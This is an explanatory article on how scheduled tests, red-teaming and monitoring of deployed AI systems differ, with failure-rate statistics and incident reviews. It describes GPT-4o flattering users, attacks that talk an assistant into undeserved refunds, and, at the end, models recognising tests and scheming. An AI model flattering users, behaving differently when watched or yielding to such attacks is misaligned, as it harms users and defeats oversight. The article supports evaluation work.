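# Monitoring and adversarial testing of deployed AI systems compared with scheduled evaluation

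## Scheduled evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

Organisations that offer an AI system to the public check it in three main ways. In a scheduled evaluation, they run a fixed set of tests before release or on set dates. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. In monitoring, the organisation measures how the system behaves from records of its real use. A testing protocol is a written plan that combines all three, covering what the organisation tests and monitors, how and when it does so, who does the work, and how it responds to each result.

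These practices are easy to confuse because they can share tools. For example, the same grading program can score a test answer and a real customer's conversation. But the two scores measure different things, and a protocol that counts one as the other will have a gap that nobody notices when reading it.

### The model and the system around it

All three practices examine AI systems, which include more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use. A deployed system is the combination people use, consisting of the model and its instructions, tools, filters, data sources and servers.

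In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a customer-support assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a day and can issue refunds. The retailer evaluates it every 90 days on 3,000 test conversations. Between evaluations, the assistant handles 18 million real conversations, or 6,000 for every test conversation.

Now suppose the retailer adds a line to the assistant's written instructions telling it to keep replies under 100 words. The model has not changed, so all the test scores its developer published still apply to it. But the assistant may leave out the sentence warning a customer that a refund will cancel a warranty, and no earlier test covers that.

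In April 2026, internal testing at the AI company Anthropic missed a drop in the quality of its coding assistant, Claude Code, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Engineers were preparing Claude Code for a new model that tended to write at length, so they added an instruction limiting final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between the assistant's actions to 25 words. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, and they released the instruction on 16 April. Users had been complaining since March about worse answers, which the company also attributed to two earlier changes to the product. While investigating, the engineers removed lines from the assistant's instructions to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the length instruction for both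 the new model and its predecessor, and the engineers withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic had tested the product with the instruction in place, but on too narrow a set of tasks. Testing the product as deployed is therefore necessary, but the tests must also be broad enough to find problems.

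*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, advises treating every change to the instructions as a change to the code, with its own evaluation run. If the model and the instructions are both due to change, it recommends testing the new model with the old instructions first and changing the instructions afterwards. It ranks changing both at once as the riskiest course. Anthropic did this when it released its length limit on the same day as the new model. The guide's rule is engineering advice rather than an experimental result, but the Anthropic case is a fair illustration of the reason for it.

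Other components can do the same damage or worse. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting Nazi references, sometimes unprompted. The Grok team traced the behaviour to an update to code upstream of the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across several of OpenAI's models. The rates often changed more while a model was in service than when a new model replaced it, although the largest swings were greater at replacement. OpenAI was also updating the system's instructions and making other adjustments during those months, so the study could not separate the effects of these updates from those of changes in what users asked. Whatever the cause, tests scheduled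 around model releases could miss changes that happen between them.

### What each practice can see

Scheduled evaluations mostly use inputs that somebody chose. Williams and colleagues describe the usual mix before a release as synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real prompts picked because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. Such a set is good for stress-testing but a poor guide to how often a failure will occur among ordinary users, because their prompts are different. The most familiar form of scheduled evaluation is the automated benchmark, in which a program runs a fixed list of tasks and scores the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dated January 2026, recommends benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot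 meet every evaluation objective.

In red-teaming, the tester sees how the system responds and tries again, rather than working through a fixed list. A single success proves that the weakness exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the method as empirically effective at finding vulnerabilities, but notes that red teams sometimes miss them and that the work is harder where several AI systems interact. Current practice mixes manual and automated attacks. Automation has made the term less clear, because a program that fires the same 5,000 attacks at every new version is hard to distinguish from a benchmark. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites complaints that nobody has settled which activities count as red-teaming. A workable test is whether the attacker adapts. If the attacks stay fixed, the exercise is a scheduled evaluation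 with hostile inputs, even if it is called red-teaming.

In monitoring, the inputs are realistic because they come from users, but nobody has written down the right answers in advance. When the retailer tests its assistant with a made-up customer, the evaluator knows whether that customer deserves a refund, but when a real customer reports a broken kettle, the retailer has only the customer's word and perhaps a photograph.

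| | Scheduled evaluation | Red-teaming | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the inputs? | Evaluators, who write or select them | Attackers, human or automated, who adapt as they go | Users |
| Does anyone know the right answer beforehand? | Usually | Partly: testers decide in advance what counts as a failure | Rarely; confirmation comes late or never |
| What period do the results cover? | The time of the test, for the version under test | The length of the exercise | All the time for which records exist |
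| Can harm occur before discovery? | Not from a test on an isolated copy; a fault that starts after the test can harm users until someone notices | Not on an isolated copy; on the live system an attack can cause real harm | Yes, unless a check stops the output before it takes effect |

The last row covers detection delay, the time from the start of a problem to its discovery. If the retailer relied on its evaluations alone, a fault that appeared the day after one of them could run for almost 90 days. Monitoring can shorten that to hours, but the fault will usually have affected a customer before it is detected.

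The approaches in these columns can overlap. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and graded the replies. This method tests a model before release on real users' inputs, but it requires records kept from an earlier deployment.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of the state of monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works on AI testing, published it in March 2026.

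NIST defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering, once a system is at least partly in operation. The definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not economic trends or the spread of AI through society. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop go further in *Position*, a paper addressed to governments, and want monitoring to connect data on how people use AI with data on incidents and effects across whole sectors. Under the NIST definition, the retailer's 90-day test would be monitoring, because the assistant is already in service. The narrower sense, measurement from records of real use, separates monitoring from such tests, which fail in different ways from it.

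Rao and colleagues expanded an initial set of 23 papers to 87. Between April and May 2025, the center also held three online workshops for more than 200 people in total: 33 staff of federal agencies, 26 outside specialists, and 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the document elsewhere gives a total of over 250. Nobody recorded the sessions. Two reviewers sorted the organisers' notes and excerpts from the papers by theme, and arrived at six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies these categories to the invented retailer.

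| Category | NIST's question, in short | What the retailer might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow the refund policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times, failed look-ups of orders |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often customers give up and ask for a person |
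| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to talk the assistant into refunds that nobody owes |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether replies include notices that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers fare worse than others |

The categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges, and are mainly useful as a checklist. For example, a team that monitors only response times and error messages covers just one of the six categories.

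Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology as "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and some did not know the plan for responding to an anomaly (a record or pattern that departs from an established baseline, harmful or not). A central obstacle to monitoring functionality is that correct labels for live data are, according to research the document cites, "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The document also lists detecting drift, a gradual change in what users send or in how the system performs, as an unsolved difficulty.

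This is evidence about what practitioners believed and what the literature contained. The paper did not test any monitoring method, and it covered literature only up to June 2025, so it leaves out later work such as the study by Williams and colleagues. Still, more than 200 people who work on these systems report that they lack trusted guidelines, so a vendor who promises a proven monitoring standard needs to justify that claim.

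The survey also left open how often to monitor. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked. Others asked whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to events, and what should prompt a new evaluation. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 9 March 2026, lists the right cadence as an open question. So the retailer can't use NIST AI 800-4 to decide whether 90 days is a sensible interval. One partial answer is to set triggers, which are events, such as a model update, that require a new test regardless of the date.

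### Four numbers for judging a detector

The retailer's staff cannot read all 200,000 conversations a day, so they need detectors, which are rules, statistical tests or models that raise an alert from records of use. Examples include a rule that flags every refund above 500 dollars and an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another system's outputs.

The detection rate is the share of real problems that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Williams and colleagues report both rates for a language model asked to classify each conversation in a mixture as a test or as genuine use. Tests take the place of problems here. The detection rate was between 98.9% and 100% for each kind of traditional test, and the false-positive rate was 5.38%, the share of genuine conversations that the model classified as tests. Many of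 these mistakes seem to have involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The base rate is how common the problem is among all cases. In calculator hacking, a misbehaviour described in the same study, the model uses a web browser tool to do sums but behaves as if it had run a search. The study found it 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, or about once in 2,800. At that rate the retailer would have about 70 cases a day. This figure came from an LLM judge, which also makes mistakes, so a published base rate is an estimate that includes the detector's errors.

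Precision is the share of alerts that are real problems. It matters most to the people who read the alerts, and it depends on the other three numbers. When a problem is rare, nearly all the traffic is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. A detector will therefore have much higher precision in a demonstration where half the examples are bad than it does in deployment.

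The retailer can estimate precision by having staff check a sample of alerts. The detection rate is much harder to estimate from live traffic because it requires counting the problems that raised no alert, which the records do not label. Testers can address this by inserting known problems, called planted cases, to see whether the detectors catch them.

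## What a passed test shows about rare failures

Suppose the retailer's assistant passes all 3,000 conversations in a round of testing. It may still fail in use, because a sample of that size can easily miss a rare failure. We can calculate from the sample size how common a failure could be and still go unseen.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one conversation goes wrong. The chance that it goes right is 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them go right is (1 − p)^n. A clean result becomes less likely as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the largest p still standing satisfies

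(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for any n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At 200,000 conversations a day, that allows up to 200 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the retailer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. That is 1,000 rounds of testing, which would take nearly 250 years at one round every 90 days. Customers have 3 million conversations with the assistant every 15 days, but nobody has marked those as right or wrong.

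The bound is the highest failure rate that the retailer can't rule out, and it shouldn't be treated as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds, though chosen out of caution, may backfire when used in later decisions. Drug safety has the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to apply the rule to side effects that no trial patient had, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

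### What one round can catch

The same reasoning gives the chance d that a round of n tests catches a failure at least once:

d = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a round of 3,000 test conversations has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999^3000) of producing it at least once. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. In a system that handles 200,000 conversations a day, such a failure would affect about 20 customers daily, and the round would probably miss it.

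In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security firm, applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites for AI models, the largest of which had 2,100 items. If a model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, a suite of 520 prompts will miss it 59% of the time. If the rate is once in 10,000, even 2,100 prompts will miss it 81% of the time. Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. If a failure occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The retailer's round is therefore ample for failures that occur once in 100 prompts, adequate for one in 1,000 and poor for one in 10,000.

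Comparing two versions takes more tests than finding a failure does. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate requires about 3,679 prompts for each version, which is more than the retailer's round includes.

### How long a fault lasts before a test finds it

Suppose a fault appears at a random moment between two rounds and stays until a round catches it. On average, half an interval, T/2, passes before the next round. Each round has a chance d of catching the fault, so it takes 1/d rounds on average, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. Every round after the first adds a full interval T. The mean detection delay is therefore

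T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

With T = 90 days and d = 26%, this comes to about 300 days. Even a test that always detects the problem leaves an average delay of 45 days, which only more frequent rounds can reduce. The table gives the results for the retailer.

| How often the failure occurs | Failures per day | Chance that one round catches it | Mean delay | Failures before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
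| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 95% | 50 days | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 26% | 300 days | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 3% | 8 years | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.3% | 82 years | 6,000 |

The last column levels off at 6,000 because there are 6,000 real conversations for every test, so customers will encounter a rare failure about 6,000 times for each time it appears in testing.

For the fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, testing every 45 days would cut the mean delay to about 150 days. Doubling each round to 6,000 conversations would do nearly as well, because the delay for rare faults depends mainly on the total number of conversations tested in a year.

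The formula also assumes that every round is a fresh sample. If the retailer runs the same 3,000 conversations each time, no round will reveal a fault that none of them triggers. Repeating some conversations helps in comparing versions, but part of each round should be new.

### When the arithmetic does not apply

All these figures assume that testers sample inputs in the same proportions as in real use, that the tests are independent, that the grading is correct, and that the system has not changed since the retailer tested it.

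The first assumption is the hardest to meet. If no test includes a customer who sends a photograph of a receipt, the retailer learns nothing from 3,000 passes about how the system handles one. Kaur points out that a clean test alone places no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because a fault may affect a type of input that is common in use but almost absent from the tests. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising for prompts meant as attacks, and the comparison does not show how closely they resemble real attacks. The retailer's best remedy is to draw test conversations at random from recent traffic and have staff work out the right answers.

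Tests are not independent when testers write many conversations from a few templates, because the assistant tends to pass or fail all the variants of a template together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the retailer's 3,000 tests came from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The round would then be equivalent to about 880 independent tests, and the upper limit from the rule of three would be 680 failures a day instead of 200. This is an approximation, as Kaur notes, but clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

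Users receive individual responses, but published test results don't always give the failure rate per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card reports failures only by prompt, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from it.

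Grading errors work in both directions. If the retailer's LLM judge detects only 80% of real failures, a clean round allows 250 failures a day. False positives push the reported rate up instead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the rate that a judge will report, on average:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

If one conversation in 10,000 is a real failure and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, the reported failure rate will be about 1%, a hundred times too high. In a round of 3,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 30, and most likely none would be a real failure. Staff can reread 30 in an afternoon, so there is little excuse for reporting the judge's figure unchecked.

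### Repeated attempts and red-team success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. How often an assistant fails in deployment also depends on how many customers try the attack, which this rate doesn't measure. Suppose a red team persuades the retailer's assistant to issue undeserved refunds in 40% of its attempts. If customers try the same attack in 20 conversations a day and succeed equally often, the assistant will issue eight undeserved refunds a day, or one per 25,000 conversations.

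The figure also depends on how many attempts the testers allowed. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 63% chance in 100 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* takes the figure of 392 attempts from a published comparison of two methods of attacking Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the researchers had given the first method 392 responses per prompt and the second only one. The paper also reports a separate test that used no attack technique, only plain harmful prompts sent 50 times each to a smaller Llama 2 model with its randomness set high. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

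Testers can't put an average success rate straight into the formula, because some prompts work more often than others. If every prompt works 20% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed on about 89% of prompts. If a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the average is also 20%, but ten attempts will succeed on only 20% of prompts. Testers therefore need several responses to each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single response from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority verdict on 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts, and recommends at least three samples. Attempts also probably aren't independent when a customer keeps trying within one conversation, because the assistant's earlier replies influence its later ones and the customer learns from them.

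A red team that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Kaur counts an expert's 100 messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, as one attempt. Treating them as 100 independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence. The result is informative if the team would probably have broken a weak system but not a sound one. In Kaur's invented example, the team has a 90% chance of breaking the weak system and a 10% chance of breaking the sound one. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with the sound system, so a single campaign is strong evidence. If the team would break the sound system 85% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5. Testers can measure the chance of breaking a weak system by running the same campaign against a version that they know to be weak. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such versions but almost never report the result.

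### Failure-free operation as evidence

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software for aircraft or railways almost never fails. The best-known requirement in their field was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

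They preferred to calculate the chance of future failures directly, which requires a prior belief about the failure rate. They expressed that belief with two numbers, a and b, the parameters of a gamma distribution. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer with no prior opinion, software that has run for time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

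The formula works for conversations as well as hours. After 3,000 clean tests, there is an even chance that the next 3,000 conversations will all go well, and the assistant handles that many in about 22 minutes. The chance of a full day without a failure is 3,000/203,000, or about 1.5%. This estimate is too pessimistic if the retailer knows from experience that similar versions behaved well. But when the target is far beyond the amount of testing, confidence in meeting it has to come mostly from prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who needs a median of a million hours before failure, but tests for only a thousand, must more or less believe before testing that the system meets the target.

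Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such a strong belief and found each too weak. A development method that has succeeded in all n attempts has an estimated chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, so ten successes still leave about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. Finding and fixing faults helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. In one command and control system, raising the mean time to failure less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much total testing. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not by several orders of magnitude.

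Littlewood and Strigini were writing about conventional software, whereas an AI assistant chooses its words partly at random. Their calculation still applies because it uses only the record of successes and failures, not how the product works inside. The stakes differ because the retailer can tolerate a few bad refunds a day, while an airline can't tolerate a few crashes a day. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest, more practically, designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be near-perfect. If staff had to approve every refund above 500 dollars, the tests would need to support only a modest claim about the assistant's reliability.

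### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A pass-or-fail record doesn't distinguish a query that has no chance of producing a bad reply from one that produces a bad reply once in 50 attempts on average and happened to pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to predict failures at a larger scale. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, and a larger deployment will include queries where it is higher still.

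The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores from the test. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extends the line to rarer queries. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p for the highest-scoring query by the same factor.

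Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore produce no bad replies and still indicate a risk of them at 100,000 queries.

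To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Using four Claude models, they ran tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

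These results are encouraging, but the misses could be large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, the probabilities were often tiny, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and searched them for a telltale keyword. In cases where no test query produced the keyword more than half the time but a query in the larger set did, the method predicted that such a query would appear 75% of the time.

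The forecasts can fail in several ways. With only ten scores, an unlucky test set can tilt the line. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't examine changes in what users ask or attackers who adapt. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while the retailer would need nearly four to go from 3,000 conversations to 18 million.

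The method also needs near misses. If the assistant has the wrong refund policy for one rarely sold product, it will fail every time a customer asks about that product, but the error will cause no other failures. The error will not affect the test scores unless a test mentions the product.

Researchers are working on more efficient ways to estimate small probabilities. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many replies at once and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in failure. They judge this from the model's internal representations, which a retailer renting its model from another company usually can't see. Another approach searches for inputs that trigger the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this search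 often finds no such inputs for the rarest targets, which makes the estimate zero. Someone using this method could therefore conclude that a system is safe when the search has failed.

Jones and colleagues also propose running their forecasts on live traffic. Developers could then use the highest elicitation probability among recent queries to anticipate a failure before the first one occurs. Repeating the forecasts would also make them less vulnerable to changes in what users ask.

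## Where scheduled tests miss problems, and what only they can do

A round of tests can be large, well sampled and correctly graded, and still mislead the retailer a month later. By then, engineers may have changed the system, customers may be asking for different things, or attackers may have found new tricks. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. In any of these cases, the scores can stay good while the service gets worse.

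### Changes to the system after the test

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users of its Claude models began to complain about poor answers in early August 2025. By the end of the month, the complaints were frequent enough for the company to investigate, and its engineers found three separate faults in the servers and software that run the models.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
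|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model start going to servers set up for very long inputs. This affects about 0.8% of the model's requests. |
| 25 and 26 August | Two software changes bring new faults. One occasionally puts Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes discards the most likely next word. |
| 29 August | A routine change to the way servers share the load sends many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rise sharply. |
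| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers. |
| 2 to 12 September | Engineers correct the routing and withdraw the two software changes. |
| 18 September | The routing fix reaches the last of the outside platforms that offer Claude. |

The routing fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

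Anthropic's usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group, didn't catch these faults. The company says this was because it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. To see how easily noise can hide such a fault, suppose one affects 0.8% of the retailer's conversations and cuts the share of good replies among them from 95% to 75%. The overall score then falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the score of a 3,000-conversation round by about 0.4 points. If the fault affected 16% of conversations, the score would fall by 3.2 points. The retailer would notice that drop, but only if its test conversations went through the same servers as its customers' conversations.

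Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. Privacy rules had slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so the company promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening those rules.

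A fault of this kind usually starts on the day of a deployment and affects some servers or products but not others. The retailer can see that pattern only if it records the software version and server for every conversation. The pattern is harder to see when faults overlap. Anthropic's three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random variation.

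Much the same happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Besides the limit on reply length, Anthropic traced the complaints to two earlier changes. On 4 March it reduced the amount of reasoning the assistant did by default, to shorten long waits. Its tests had correctly shown that answers would be slightly worse and waits much shorter, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse answers. It reversed the change on 7 April because users preferred better answers, even with longer waits.

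The other change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had gone idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Some users did their own monitoring. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files.

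All three changes came and went within 47 days. A company that tested every 90 days could have missed the whole episode.

### Changes in what people use it for

The retailer's test set reflects what customers were asking when somebody wrote it. If the retailer then starts selling furniture, customers will ask about assembly and missing screws, but the old tests will still pass. The sign of this gap is a growing share of real conversations that resemble nothing in the test set, with complaints concentrated in those conversations.

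Williams and colleagues measured how much such changes matter between two versions of a model. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its predecessor's deployment and from its own, then compared the rates of misbehaviour. The change in conversations alone would have made a forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That error is modest, but the two versions were closely related, and the researchers warn against assuming the same after a major change in a model's capabilities.

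A change in use also contributed to a well-known failure of pre-release testing. OpenAI began rolling out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Staff monitored early use over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

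OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release:

- The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
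- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI put more weight on the evaluations and the user trial than on the experts, and later called that decision wrong. The trial was also a weaker check than it appeared, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had just added the same kind of rating to its training signals, and says such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by a measure that had probably helped to cause the fault.

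OpenAI later wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in such advice than in help with code. But this shift in use doesn't excuse the gap in the tests, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

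### Attackers who learn

Suppose the retailer's tests include 50 known ways of talking the assistant into an undeserved refund, and engineers improve the assistant until it resists them all. Fraudsters notice which tricks have stopped working and try others. The test score stays at 100%, while refunds on doubtful claims rise. These claims often come in clusters with similar wording. The accounts department may see the losses weeks before anyone connects them with the assistant.

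Adding attackers' new tricks to the test set helps until they adapt again, and it makes the scores harder to interpret. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI explains that its earlier tests for forbidden content had become too easy to show further progress. The company therefore built harder ones from cases that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A test set made of past failures can still show whether a known weakness has returned.

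### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models by showing them 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, with up to five questions about whether each record came from a test. A model's score is the chance that a randomly chosen test looked more like a test to it than a randomly chosen piece of real use did, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

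Using a fixed set of questions lowered some of these scores by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between many of the models. The scores are meant as an upper bound because the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. The bound holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

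Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers search it to find out how often the models think about being tested without being prompted to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared the full reasoning of one Claude model with a summarised version. Anthropic has also looked at a model's internal activity for signs that the model recognised a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The table also includes the rates that Williams and colleagues found.

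| Source | Model and material | Share with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2, tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 26.8% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2, tests for cheating on tasks | 1.2% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2, real ChatGPT use | 0.018% |
| OpenAI | o3, safety tests early and late in one stage of training | 2%, rising to 20.6% |
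| *Value Leakage* | Claude Opus 4.8, one task, full reasoning | 5.1% |
| *Value Leakage* | The same task, summarised reasoning | 2.6% |
| *Evaluation Awareness* | Claude Mythos Preview, behavioural tests, internal activity | about 29% |

The rows use different definitions, so they aren't directly comparable, but relying on written remarks clearly misses a good deal. In the Mythos Preview tests, internal activity pointed to recognition in 6.8% of turns, but the model also mentioned it in only 0.3%. The figures from *Value Leakage* suggest that testers who see only summaries, as outsiders often do, will find about half of what the full reasoning contains.

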